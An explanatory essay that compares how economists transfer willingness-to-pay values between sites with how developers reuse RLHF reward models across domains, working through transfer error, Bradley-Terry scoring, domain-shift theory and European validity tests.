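# Lessons from economic benefit transfer for reusing human preference data across domains

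## What benefit transfer is and how it resembles reusing a reward model

Benefit transfer means taking a value that researchers measured in one place and using it as an estimate for another place where nobody has measured it. Government agencies use it mostly for things that have no market price, such as clean water, a day's fishing or a lower risk of illness. Some economists prefer the name "value transfer".

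An environment agency may have to decide whether cleaning up a river is worth the cost. Engineers can price the works, but the benefit has no market price, and the agency may lack the money and time to survey the people living nearby properly. If another team has already surveyed households along a different river, the agency can use that team's figure, perhaps after adjusting it. This is called benefit transfer. Ready and Navrud (2005), in *Benefit Transfer*, argue that without it, US federal agencies would often have no estimate of the environmental benefit at all. The OECD's handbook *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls transfers "the bedrock of practical policy analysis".

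Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They train a reward model, which scores an AI system's answers, on human judgements about one kind of task, and then want to use it on tasks for which they have no judgements. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) starts from a situation that an agency economist would recognise, in which several reward models are available but nobody knows beforehand how closely each one matches human preferences. Published work does not seem to have connected the two literatures, so the parallel is an argument rather than a finding of either field.

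Agencies and courts transferred values for years before economists examined the practice in public. *Improving the Practice of Benefit Transfer* (2018) lists a 1984 comparison of approaches by the economist Freeman among the early work, but Ready and Navrud date the literature proper to March 1992, when the journal *Water Resources Research* published a collection of papers on the subject. Introducing the collection in *Benefit transfer analysis*, Brookshire and Neill (1992) warned that transfers "can only be as accurate as the initial benefit estimates", a line quoted by Wilson and Hoen (2006). In the same issue, Boyle and Bergstrom (1992), in *Benefit transfer studies*, complained that analysts had done most transfers "behind closed doors" and that no research programme existed to test whether the results were valid. The Association of Environmental and Resource Economists also held its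 1992 workshop on benefit transfer, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2018) keeps the proceedings online. Desvousges, Johnson and Banzhaf published one of the first major studies of validity in 1998, and the Canadian, US and British governments built up a shared library of valuation studies. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2021) still gave the lack of consensus guidance as a reason for writing *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers*.

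### Where the values come from

Some valuation studies use data on behaviour, such as how far people drive to a lake and what the trip costs them. Others use stated preferences, which are values that analysts infer from what people say in a survey they would pay or choose. Analysts usually want to estimate willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person would give up for a specified change.

Contingent valuation is the more direct kind of survey. The interviewer describes a change, such as making a river clean enough to swim in, and asks either whether the household would pay a given sum for it or what is the most it would pay. If the interviewer varies the sum across households, the analyst can estimate average willingness to pay from how quickly the share of yes answers falls as the sum rises.

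In a choice experiment, respondents instead pick between options that differ in several attributes, one of which is a cost. The OECD describes one on water conservation in Greece, Italy, Spain and Australia, in which the attributes were the ecological state of the water, the chance of restrictions on outdoor water use, and the household's water bill. From many such choices the analyst estimates how much weight each attribute carries. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on cost gives a value in money: if a better ecological state adds 0.6 to an option's appeal and each extra euro takes away 0.02, the improvement is worth 30 euros. (Those two weights are invented.)

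### From a copied number to a transferred equation

Economists call the place with the original measurement the study site and the place that needs a value the policy site. The terms come from recreation research, where the sites were lakes and reservoirs, but analysts now use them even when there is no physical site. Ready and Navrud give the example of taking the value of reducing the cancer risk from dioxin and applying it to benzene.

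The simplest method is unit value transfer: take the study site's average and use it at the policy site.

WTP_P = WTP_S

Copying a value unchanged is quite defensible when a unit of the good is much the same everywhere. Guidelines from 1997 gave US highway planners a value of $11.90 for each hour saved on personal travel between cities, so they did not have to survey drivers before every new road. The EPA used a single figure of $5.5 million for each death avoided in its analysis of a rule on diesel engines. But even units that look uniform can hide a change of context. According to Resources' *Benefit Transfers and Valuation of Environmental Improvements*, most studies of mortality risk concern accidental death, which is a poor guide to the value of preventing deaths from pollution. Values for river improvements are even harder to transfer, because the people may be richer or older, the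 improvement may be larger, and there may be three other clean rivers nearby or none. The OECD finds little evidence that the conditions for copying a value unchanged hold in practice.

A common repair is to adjust for income:

WTP_P = WTP_S × (Y_P / Y_S)^e

Y_P and Y_S are income per person at the policy and study sites. The exponent e is the income elasticity of WTP, roughly the percentage by which WTP rises when income rises by one percent. With e = 1, a population with half the income has half the WTP. With e = 0, income has no effect and the formula copies the study site's WTP unchanged. Most analysts count this adjustment as a form of unit value transfer because it still transfers a single number. It also raises an ethical question that data can't settle, because it gives a clean river a lower value where people are poor. The EPA has declined to make a similar adjustment for age. It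 applies the same value per death avoided whatever the age of those at risk, despite limited evidence that WTP falls with age.

Function transfer reuses an equation instead of a number. Analysts at the study site estimate how WTP varies with factors such as income, distance and substitutes. The agency then puts the policy site's characteristics into that equation, keeping the coefficients unchanged. A small example with invented numbers shows how much the methods' estimates can differ.

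Suppose that households at the study site would pay 60 euros a year on average for a cleaner river. Their average income is 40,000 euros, they live 10 kilometres from the river, and they have three other clean rivers within reach. At the policy site income averages 30,000 euros, people live 5 kilometres away, and there is only one other clean river. Copying gives 60 euros. Adjusting for income with e = 1 gives 60 × (30/40) = 45 euros, or about 52 if e is 0.5. Now let the study site's equation be

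WTP = 50 + 0.8 × income in thousands − 1 × kilometres − 4 × other clean rivers

which returns 50 + 32 − 10 − 12 = 60 at the study site, as it should. At the policy site it gives 50 + 24 − 5 − 4 = 65 euros. Lower income pulls the figure down by 8 euros, but the shorter distance and the scarcity of other rivers push it up by 13. An agency that corrected only for income would have moved the value in the wrong direction, if the equation is right.

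Ready and Navrud list the conditions a benefit function must meet to transfer well. The attributes of the good and of the people must vary enough at the study site to estimate the coefficients. The policy site must fall within the range of the original data. Preferences must also be similar in both places, so that an extra kilometre deters people equally at either river.

A single study rarely has enough variation for all this, so economists also estimate functions from many studies at once using meta-regression, a regression whose observations are the results of earlier studies. The OECD's illustrative equation for wetlands includes the type of site, the size of the change, income and whether the respondents were visitors. It also includes the question format and the year of the survey, since different ways of asking produce different answers. The policy site has no survey, so the analyst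 has to decide which question format to assume when predicting its value.

### Measuring the error

To find out how good a transfer is, researchers carry out an original study at the policy site too and compare. Economists call this a convergent validity test. The usual measure is transfer error:

transfer error = |transferred WTP − measured WTP| / measured WTP × 100%

If a survey at the invented policy site found a value of 50 euros, copying would be off by 20%, the income adjustment by 10% and the function by 30%. An invented example can't show which method is best, but real tests have produced similar surprises, and Ready and Navrud call the evidence that functions beat unit values "mixed at best".

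The formula has a quirk that matters for reading any published average. Predict 20 euros where the truth is 80, and the error is 60/80, or 75%. Predict 80 where the truth is 20, and it is 60/20, or 300%. Both predictions are wrong by a factor of four. An underestimate can never score worse than 100% so long as values are positive, while an overestimate has no ceiling, so a method that tends to guess low will look better than it deserves. Researchers who have surveyed two sites usually test the transfer in both directions, and for this pair they would report an average error of 187.5%, a figure that describes neither transfer. The logarithm of the ratio treats both alike:

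|ln(20/80)| = |ln(80/20)| ≈ 1.39

Economists' tests typically report the percentage all the same.

The "true" value in these tests is itself a survey estimate with sampling noise. Ready and Navrud give an example in which a good is worth exactly $100 at both sites and each survey's estimate has a standard deviation of $20. Even a perfect transfer would then show an average error of 24%, which makes the average errors of 40 or 50% that tests often find look less alarming.

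Noise also makes ordinary significance tests a poor way to judge a transfer. With a small sample, two quite different values can turn out "not significantly different", while with a very large one, even a trivial difference is significant. An equivalence test instead treats two values as different unless the data show that the gap between them is smaller than a stated tolerance.

### What a reward model is

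Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

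Each preference compares two responses to the same prompt. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator marks the first as better, which produces one data point.

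To turn such marks into scores, developers mostly use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Writing each strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number, turns this into

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance of winning. So do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference counts. For each pair the training loss is

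loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the two responses score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when the annotator chose the other. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the average loss over all pairs is low.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options, and the training procedure as maximum likelihood estimation of that model. Analysts fit closely related models to data from choice experiments. The survey also cautions that when people disagree, pooling their judgements produces a single score that depends on how the developer sampled and combined them, not a neutral "human preference". The same caution applies to average WTP.

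A choice experiment gives values in euros because it includes a cost attribute, but a reward model has no price to work from. Its scores have no unit or natural zero, so a percentage error would mean nothing. Developers instead measure pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the human-preferred response the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers ultimately want a better language model rather than a better classifier of pairs.

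Labels are scarce for reasons that would be familiar to the river agency. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and the buyer can expect to throw away much of the early batches. Developers who want labels in mathematics or programming have to book annotators weeks ahead. Labels also become less useful as the model changes, because comparisons are most useful when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. The shortage is probably worse in subjects such as medicine and law, where only a trained person can judge which of two answers is better.

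Developers can only partly work around the shortage. In mathematics, they can build preference pairs automatically by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one, but this doesn't work for tasks without a correct answer, such as writing a letter of condolence. They can also use labels from an AI model, which cost less than a cent each. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels have low noise and high bias, while human labels have high noise and low bias. Many teams new to the field skip human data and use AI labels or somebody else's reward model.

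### How the two problems line up

A developer who reuses someone else's reward model is in the same position as the agency. The source domain is the one whose preference data was used to train the model, and the target domain is the one where the developer wants to use it. Zero-shot transfer means using the model in the target domain without any preference labels from that domain.

Domains, like sites, can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the cases differ, but the same case would get the same judgement. For example, households at the policy site are poorer, but a household with a given income and distance from the river would pay the same at either site. Under conditional shift, the same case gets a different judgement. For example, readers with a question about a drug may prefer a long, cautious answer that programmers would mark down as padding. Function transfer can correct for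 covariate shift but not for conditional shift, which is why Ready and Navrud require similar preferences at the two sites.

An attribute-based score is the method most similar to a value function. People or models rate each response on separate qualities such as accuracy, clarity and length, and the developer combines the ratings using weights estimated in the source domain. An ordinary reward model falls between this and a copied average. The developer reuses it unchanged, as the agency reuses the 60 euros, but unlike a copied average, its scores vary with the response.

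| Benefit transfer | Reusing a reward model |
|---|---|
| Study site | Source domain |
| Policy site | Target domain |
| Mean WTP, copied unchanged | Score from an existing reward model, used unchanged |
| Value function, with the policy site's characteristics put in | Attribute-based score, with ratings of the new responses put in |
| Function estimated from many studies | Reward model trained on many domains |
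| Original survey at the policy site, as a check | Human comparisons from the target domain, as a check |
| Transfer error | Share of pairs in the wrong order (100% minus pairwise accuracy) |

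## When a preference estimate should carry over: the theory

Economists' conditions for a valid transfer began as a practical checklist. In the 1980s the EPA had six months to value cleaner water on 21 stretches of river affected by pulp and paper mills, too little time for new surveys. Desvousges, Naughton and Parsons (1992), in *Benefits transfer*, describe the five criteria they used to choose studies to borrow from. The original study must be sound, with adequate data and correct methods. The change it valued must be similar to the change expected at the policy site, because willingness to pay (WTP) probably doesn't rise in a straight line with water quality. The study must report how WTP varies with household characteristics. The sites and their populations must be alike, or the study must also show how WTP varies with features of the site. Finally, the markets for the two sites must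 be alike, unless the study has usable figures for what it costs people to visit the river and its substitutes. The OECD adds time as a consideration, since incomes rise and clean rivers become more or less scarce.

The criteria left very little to transfer. Nine of the 21 stretches would hardly improve. For the other 12, the economists found eight candidate studies and rejected five, including one of a large western lake, one of sites where anglers pay a fee, and two that gave a single value for many rivers. The remaining three studies covered two rivers, the Charles in Boston and the Monongahela in western Pennsylvania, and even these were a poor match for the policy rivers. Around the Charles, 39% of people had a college education, compared with between 10 and 19% around the policy rivers. The Charles had about 716,000 households in its market area, while the Black River in New York had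 about 6,400.

Stricter matching isn't always better, because a narrow definition of the good leaves fewer studies and gives one odd result more weight, as Johnston and colleagues point out. But adjustments can't fix every mismatch. In their example, the same increase in bowhead whales has a quite different value to Arctic communities that hunt whales for food than to tourists who watch them. The kind of value has to match too. A charter boat owner's profit and the passengers' benefit come from the same fishing trip, but they belong to different people and measure different things. Beyond a few core factors such as income, Johnston and colleagues find no agreement on which characteristics must match.

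### Differences nobody has measured

*The Benefit-Transfer Challenges*, by Boyle, Kuminoff and colleagues, sets out four conditions that a transfer must meet if its estimate is to approach the true value as the data grow. Three of them are described here. First, the equation must have the right form. Second, the analyst must have data on the people who will actually benefit. A census may not supply this, because visitors to a beach can differ from the average household nearby. Third, characteristics that the analyst can't observe must not change what the improvement is worth to people. If the value of cleaner air depends on a family's health and nobody recorded it, two populations that look alike in the data can value cleaner air differently, and the transfer fails this condition.

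The fourth condition is that people must not have sorted themselves between the two sites according to tastes that the data don't capture. For example, those who care most about clean air may have moved away from the smelter years ago. There is no simple test for such sorting. Boyle and colleagues think it matters less after a surprise, such as the discovery of a cancer cluster, because nobody could move beforehand. A value measured after a surprise may not suit a place with long-known contamination, where the people who minded most have had years to leave. The same problem can arise without anyone moving, because people may come to like the surroundings they grew up with.

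For example, economists infer many of the values that the EPA uses for avoided deaths from the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs. These workers aren't comparable to the population that pollution harms. EPA (2024) acknowledges that they are of working age, fit enough to work, and willing to take relatively risky jobs, while pollution also harms the old, the sick and the cautious. The agency's decision to use the figures anyway is defensible, and its science advisers judged in 2000 that they were the best available for valuing reductions in cancer.

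### Three sources of error

Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, divide transfer errors into three kinds. Measurement error is already in the original value and comes from sampling and from the many judgements and technical assumptions researchers make. Generalization error arises when an analyst applies the value to an unstudied site, and Rosenberger and Stanley expect it to grow as that site becomes less like the original one.

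Publication selection bias comes from the choice of which results appear in print. Journals favor new methods and findings, as Johnston and colleagues also observe, while an agency would often prefer a routine, fully documented survey of an ordinary river. Selection can also distort the numbers. Suppose a cleaner river is really worth 20 euros per household, each survey has a standard error of 15 euros, and journals print only values significantly different from zero. An estimate must then be at least 29 euros to be published (ignoring the rare significant negative result), so every published value is at least 9 euros too high. Averaging more published studies won't remove this bias. Rosenberger and Stanley propose more standardized methods, closer adherence to transfer protocols, and an electronic journal whose main purpose would be to record value estimates in full.

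These errors can offset each other. If a survey overstates the value at the study site by 10 euros, and the true value at the policy site is 10 euros higher than at the study site, copying the estimate gives the correct value. Johnston and colleagues therefore qualify the old warning that a transfer can only be as accurate as the original estimate. A more accurate original study improves transfers on average, but it can make a particular transfer less accurate.

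### Copy or adjust?

A little algebra shows what adjustment can and can't fix. Let the average value at a site be

V = a + b·x + u

where x is a measured characteristic such as average income, b is the change in value for each unit of x, and u is whatever is peculiar to the site. A much-loved waterfall that no survey recorded would be part of u. Write S for the study site and P for the policy site, and assume for now that a and b are the same at both.

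Copying uses V_S as the estimate of V_P. The true value differs from it by

V_P − V_S = b(x_P − x_S) + (u_P − u_S)

Function transfer starts from the same study average but adjusts it with b̂, the slope that the analyst estimated from households at the study site. The transferred value is V_S + b̂(x_P − x_S), and the true value differs from it by

(b − b̂)(x_P − x_S) + (u_P − u_S)

The last term is the same in both. Adjustment replaces an error from ignoring the slope with an error from estimating it badly, and neither method touches u. (Any sampling error in the study average also passes through both methods unchanged.)

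Suppose that b is 0.8 euros per 1,000 euros of income and that its estimate has a standard error of 0.2. Ignoring u for now, if the policy site is richer by 2,000 euros, copying gives an error of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 euros, while a function whose slope is off by one standard error gives one of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 euros. If it is richer by 20,000 euros, the errors are 16 and 4 euros. In both cases, the function's error is a quarter of the copying error.

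Suppose instead that the slope of 0.8 is right for the study site but wrong for the policy site. Policy-site households with the study site's average income would still pay 60 euros, but WTP at the policy site falls by 0.2 euros for each extra 1,000 euros of income, perhaps because richer families spend their summers elsewhere. Since average income is 20,000 euros higher at the policy site, the true average WTP there is 56 euros. Copying the study site's average of 60 euros gives an error of 4 euros, while using the function gives an estimate of 60 + 16 = 76 euros, an error of 20.

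| Slope at the policy site | Income gap (euros) | Error from copying (euros) | Error from the function (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, estimate off by 0.2 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8, estimate off by 0.2 | 20,000 | 16 | 4 |
| −0.2, estimate 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 2 |
| −0.2, estimate 0.8 | 20,000 | 4 | 20 |

In this simple case, the slope determines whether an agency gains or loses by adjusting, and the size of the gap determines only how much. Copying is the same as using a slope of zero, so adjusting helps when the estimated slope is closer to the right slope than zero is. If the right slope is 0.8, adjusting with any slope between 0 and 1.6 is better than copying. With a standard error of 0.2, sampling noise would almost never push the estimate outside that range, so a slope that is wrong for the policy site is a much more serious danger than a noisy one.

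The same test applies to the common income adjustment. With an average of 60 euros at an income of 40,000, an elasticity of 1 implies a slope of 1.5 euros per 1,000. If the right slope is 0.8, the adjustment overshoots by 0.7 euros for every additional 1,000 euros of income, while copying the average unadjusted undershoots by 0.8, so the adjustment is hardly worth making.

Putting u back doesn't change which method is better on average, as long as u is unrelated to income and to the error in the slope. But it can easily hide the difference. Suppose u_P − u_S is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 euros. With the correct slope of 0.8 and an income gap of 2,000 euros, copying would still come closer to the truth than adjusting in about 47% of transfers. With a gap of 20,000 euros, the share falls to about 21%. So researchers who test transfers between similar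 sites should expect each method to come closer about half the time, even when adjustment is better on average.

### What the usual advice assumes

The usual advice is to copy values between similar sites and to use a function between dissimilar ones. Bateman, Brouwer and colleagues argued for this in *Making benefit transfers work* and tested it with a common survey in five European countries. They argue that an average smooths out a sample's quirks, while a few unusual respondents can shift an estimated coefficient. Between similar sites, this noise may outweigh the benefit of adjusting for differences. Between dissimilar sites, the differences are large enough that the function works better despite the noise.

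The advice to switch needs some justification beyond the algebra above, because a noisy slope adds little error when the gap it multiplies is small.

One possibility is that the function has many noisy coefficients. If it includes five other characteristics that don't matter much, multiplying each coefficient by the gap between the sites might typically add an error of 1 euro. If those errors are independent, together they come to about 2.2 euros. With an income gap of 2,000 euros, the function then errs by about 2.3 euros and copying by 1.6. With a gap of 20,000, the function errs by about 4.6 and copying by 16. Copying therefore does better when the income gap is small and the function does better when it is large, as Bateman and colleagues expect. But this pattern appears only because the other five gaps stayed the same while the income gap changed. If all six shrink together, the function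 keeps whatever advantage it had. So "similar" sites have to be alike in the characteristics that matter while still differing considerably in the others.

The switch can also happen when the function doesn't reproduce the study site's own average. A straight line fitted by ordinary least squares passes through the average of its data, but equations for yes-or-no answers or for the logarithm of WTP may not once their predictions are converted back into average euros. A meta-regression may also miss the study site's average. Suppose the function is 3 euros out at the study site and the error in its slope is in the same direction. It then errs by 3.4 euros when the income gap is 2,000 euros and by 7 when the gap is 20,000, while copying still errs by 1.6 and 16. The two methods break even at a gap of 5,000 euros. However, an analyst who knows about the 3-euro error can correct it, which removes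 the reason for copying.

With a meta-regression, adding the miss back may be a mistake, because part of the miss is u_S, the study site's own peculiarity, which averaging over many sites dilutes. If u varies equally and independently across sites, removing u_S entirely would cut the typical error from u by about 29%. The policy site's own peculiarity, u_P, remains no matter how many other sites the analyst includes.

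Bateman and colleagues also give advice that fits the algebra better. They would include only factors that should matter everywhere according to economic theory: the size of the improvement, the distance to the site, the availability of substitutes, and income. A variable that reflects local circumstances may improve the fit at the study site, but its coefficient may be wrong for the policy site. This happened in the case where the function was off by 20 euros. A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy in the source domain runs a similar risk.

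The usual advice might also fail because sites that differ greatly in income may differ in tastes too, so the function's slope is most likely to be wrong when the adjustment is largest. Johnston and colleagues note that in transfers between countries, values from the most similar sites, adjusted only for income, have often been more accurate than those from functions.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

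Covariate shift and conditional shift also have exact definitions. Let x be everything the model can observe about a case and y the human judgement. Covariate shift means that

P_source(x) ≠ P_target(x), while P_source(y | x) = P_target(y | x)

Under conditional shift, the second equality fails. In the river example, the shift is covariate if average income differs but a, b and u stay the same, and conditional if the slope changes from 0.8 to −0.2. For a reward model, x is a prompt with two responses, and y is the annotator's choice between them.

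Whether a shift is covariate or conditional depends on what x includes. If two rivers appear identical in the data but one has an unrecorded waterfall, their difference in value looks like conditional shift, and it becomes covariate shift once the analyst records waterfalls. Similarly, doctors and patients may rank the same two medical answers differently. If the data don't show who is judging, a move from one group to the other is conditional shift, which can't be detected by examining the prompts and responses.

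### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one domain can be expected to work in another. They give the example of a spam filter that a developer trained on one group's email and wants to use for somebody new. The new user gets different email but probably agrees with the others about what spam is. Their theory concerns yes-or-no classification, which fits a reward model well enough, since for each pair the model has to say which response people prefer. The error ε is then the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. For any model h from a given class, they proved that

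ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

where S now stands for the source domain and T for the target domain.

The first term, ε_S(h), is the source error. A developer can estimate it from labelled pairs that the reward model didn't see in training. If the model's pairwise accuracy is 80% in the source domain, this term is 0.20.

The second term measures the divergence between the domains. Any two models in the class disagree on some proportion of source cases and some proportion of target cases. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between those proportions for any pair of models. It ignores differences between domains that could never affect the models' answers, and it can be estimated without preference labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergences of this kind by marking each case as source or target and training a classifier to tell them apart. The worse the classifier does,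 the closer the domains are. The full version of the bound includes an allowance for the error in estimating d from a finite sample, which grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks as the number of unlabelled cases rises.

The third term, λ, is the error of the best joint model. It is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no single model does well in both domains, so training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good model for the target.

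If the source error is 0.20, half the divergence is 0.08 and λ is 0.12, the target error can't exceed 0.40, so pairwise accuracy is at least 60%. Actual accuracy may be much higher, since this is a worst case. But 0.12 is an optimistic value for λ. If one annotator in ten disagrees with the majority on every pair, even a model that always predicts the majority choice has an error of 0.10 in each domain. That makes λ at least 0.20 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy to at most 52%, barely better than guessing.

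For large reward models, the bound is probably too loose to give a useful number. A language model can easily tell a medical question from a programming one, so for models that flexible the divergence is likely to be near its maximum of 2. The bound includes half the divergence, so it would be about 1 or more, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound is still useful as a list of the conditions a transfer has to meet.

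Ben-David and colleagues also assume less than covariate shift does. They need only some model in the class to do well in both domains, whereas covariate shift requires people in both domains to judge every case alike. But they expect the difference in labelling between domains to be small in practice. That is reasonable for detecting spam or deciding whether a word is a noun. It is a much bigger assumption about preferences, because the difference in labelling may be what a developer is worried about.

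A developer can't check that assumption with unlabelled data, because λ includes the error rate in the target domain, and measuring that requires target labels. Suppose the two domains contain the same mix of prompts and responses, but people in the target domain always prefer the opposite response. The divergence is zero, yet a reward model with no errors in the source domain gets every target pair wrong. Any model's error rates in the two domains add up to 1, so λ is 1. If people in the target domain had instead agreed with those in the source domain, the reward model would have made no errors in either domain, but the developer would have seen the same source labels, unlabelled pairs and divergence.

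A developer could tell these two situations apart with a few dozen human comparisons from the target domain, just as a survey at the policy site would reveal the effect of the waterfall. But the transfer would then no longer be zero-shot.

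## The same survey run at several sites

In the cleanest convergent validity tests, researchers give people at several sites the same questionnaire at about the same time. As the OECD describes, they then treat each site in turn as the policy site. They set aside that site's answers, predict its average willingness to pay (WTP) from the other sites, and compare the prediction with the average from the answers they set aside.

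### What a common questionnaire holds constant

Two surveys can give different values because they differ in the site, the size of the change, the valuation method, the year, the substitutes nearby or the people surveyed. Kerr and Sharp (2004), in *Benefit Transfer: Choice Experiment Results*, removed most of these differences by asking two populations in New Zealand's Auckland region about identical streams. Interviewers showed the same kind of choice cards to 308 people in North Shore and 311 in South Auckland. Dividing the published attribute weights by the weights on cost gives values in dollars. Clear rather than muddy water in a natural stream was worth about $66 a year to a household in North Shore and $67 in South Auckland, while an extra species of native fish was worth $11 in North Shore and $5 in South Auckland. Tests of whether the values could be transferred gave conflicting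 results, but Kerr and Sharp concluded that the two populations had different preferences.

In most studies, the good being valued has to differ slightly between sites. *Testing choice experiment for benefit transfer* (Colombo, Calatrava-Requena and Gonzalez-Roa, 2005) describes a 2002 survey about soil erosion in two watersheds in southern Spain, which used questionnaires that were identical apart from local information. The larger watershed had room for a bigger project, so respondents there considered up to 990 square kilometres of work and 200 new jobs, compared with 462 square kilometres and 130 jobs in the smaller one.

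In a real transfer, an agency usually borrows from a study with different wording, from a different year, about a slightly different good. The river survey by Bateman and colleagues suggests how much the wording alone can matter. Respondents valued the clean-up of a shorter and a longer stretch of water, and the researchers varied which came first. People in the UK would pay an average of 22 euros a year for the shorter stretch if it came first and 16 if it came second. In Denmark the figures were 29 and 21. Using the first figure to predict the second would give a 38% error in either country, even with the same river, population and year. Tests with a common questionnaire omit this source of error, so they probably make transfers look more accurate than they are in practice.

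Using the same questionnaire at every site can also hide an error that all the sites share. If the question format inflates every answer by half, true values of 20 and 30 euros become 30 and 45. Transferring the first site's value to the second gives an error of 33% with or without the inflation. These tests show how well a transfer reproduces survey results, which may be wrong.

### Early tests, and ill health in Europe

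A table in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark* (2007) collects the early results. In a 1992 test by Loomis on recreation, copying a unit value gave errors of 4 to 39%, and transferring a function gave errors of 1 to 18%. Bergland and colleagues found little difference for water quality in 1995, with errors of 25 to 45% for unit values and 18 to 41% for functions. In 1997 Kirchhoff and colleagues found that functions were much better for birdwatching (2 to 35%, against 35 to 69% for unit values) but much worse for white-water rafting (87 to 210%, against 36 to 56%).

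These ranges are hard to compare because studies that try more transfers usually find wider ranges. The table also doesn't separate stated preferences from values that economists inferred from behaviour. Still, it shows that functions don't always do better.

A larger European test found function transfer no more accurate than copying values between countries. In *Benefit transfer in Europe*, Ready, Navrud and colleagues (2004) ran simultaneous contingent valuation surveys in five countries (England, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Spain, according to Colombo and colleagues). The surveys asked what people would pay to avoid particular episodes of ill health related to air and water quality. Copying values gave an average error of 38%. Neither function transfer nor adjusting the values for health, income and other demographic differences reduced that error.

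The reason seems to be that the countries differed in ways the survey hadn't measured. Some of the 38% must be sampling noise, but Ready and colleagues found consistent differences between countries that individual characteristics couldn't explain. In the previous section's algebra, these differences belong to u, the part of a site's value that no adjustment can account for.

### Clean rivers in five countries

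The best-known case for choosing the transfer method by how similar the sites are comes from a survey by Bateman and colleagues. In 2008 they collected 3,589 questionnaires in Belgium, Denmark, Lithuania, Norway and the UK. Respondents saw pictures of four levels of water quality. They then used a card that ran from zero to 1,200 euros to choose the most their household would pay each year for an improvement from the second-lowest level to the highest. The researchers converted all sums to euros of equal purchasing power.

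The longer stretch was twice the length of the shorter one, but average WTP rose only from 31 to 37 euros. An agency that scaled the shorter stretch's value by length would have predicted 62 euros.

The countries were similar in most respects other than income. Average household income was about 9,500 euros a year in Lithuania and between 25,000 and 41,000 in the other four. Bateman and colleagues therefore expected functions to work better when the test included Lithuania and copying to work better when it did not.

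They tried two main functions. The theory-based one used only the four factors they recommend for transfers (the size of the improvement, distance, substitutes and income). The other added age and whether the respondent lived in a town, which improved the fit. The table gives the average percentage error for each policy site. The figures are from the 2009 working paper, and a journal version followed in 2011.

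| Policy site | Copying, with Lithuania | Theory-based function, with Lithuania | Better-fitting function, with Lithuania | Copying, without Lithuania | Theory-based function, without Lithuania | Better-fitting function, without Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 430 | 41 | 41 | – | – | – |
| Belgium | 47 | 72 | 80 | 28 | 77 | 72 |
| Denmark | 13 | 68 | 94 | 44 | 69 | 66 |
| Norway | 40 | 79 | 101 | 22 | 80 | 91 |
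| UK | 50 | 42 | 71 | 93 | 52 | 44 |
| Average | 116 | 61 | 77 | 47 | 69 | 68 |

As predicted, the theory-based function has roughly half the average error of copying when Lithuania is included, but copying is more accurate on average when Lithuania is excluded. The results for individual countries fit the prediction less closely.

Nearly all of the function's advantage comes from Lithuania, where the error falls from 430% to 41%. The function reduces the error slightly for the UK but increases it for Belgium, Denmark and Norway, by 55 percentage points in Denmark's case. Across these four richer countries, the average error is 38% for copying and 65% for the function, even when both draw on Lithuanian data.

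Removing Lithuania also did not make copying more accurate for the remaining countries, whose average error rose from 38% to 47%. Lithuania's low values had been pulling the copied average down, which happened to help in the UK and Denmark. (The working paper seems to weight the countries differently in the two sets of figures, but with the same weighting the error would still rise, from about 40%.) The overall average error fell from 116% to 47% because it no longer included Lithuania, the hardest case.

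The case for the theory-based function over the better-fitting one is also weaker than the averages suggest. In Lithuania the two are level at 41%. The theory-based function is ahead in the other four countries when the equations are estimated partly from Lithuanian data. Without those data, the better-fitting function, which includes age and urban residence, is more accurate in three of the four. Leaving out local variables may still be sensible, but these results are weak evidence for a general rule.

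### What the percentages hide

The working paper gives the size of each error but not its direction. The direction can be worked out from an appendix, which compares the same transfers with a second benchmark, the value predicted by a function estimated at the policy site itself. For the longer stretch in Lithuania, the theory-based function's prediction was 13% away from the measured average of 8 euros and 49% away from the benchmark of 14 euros. Only a prediction of 7 euros, an underestimate, fits both errors, because an overestimate would have to be 9 euros by the first comparison and 21 euros by the second.

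The same calculation for the other countries shows that the function's predictions were too low everywhere. The next table gives values for the longer stretch in euros per household per year. It includes an adjustment the working paper didn't test, which multiplies the copied average by the ratio of incomes (an income elasticity of 1).

| Policy site | Measured | Copied | Copied and adjusted for income | Theory-based function |
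|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 8 | 39 | 12 | 7 |
| Belgium | 48 | 29 | 50 | 16 |
| Denmark | 36 | 32 | 44 | 11 |
| Norway | 47 | 30 | 26 | 12 |
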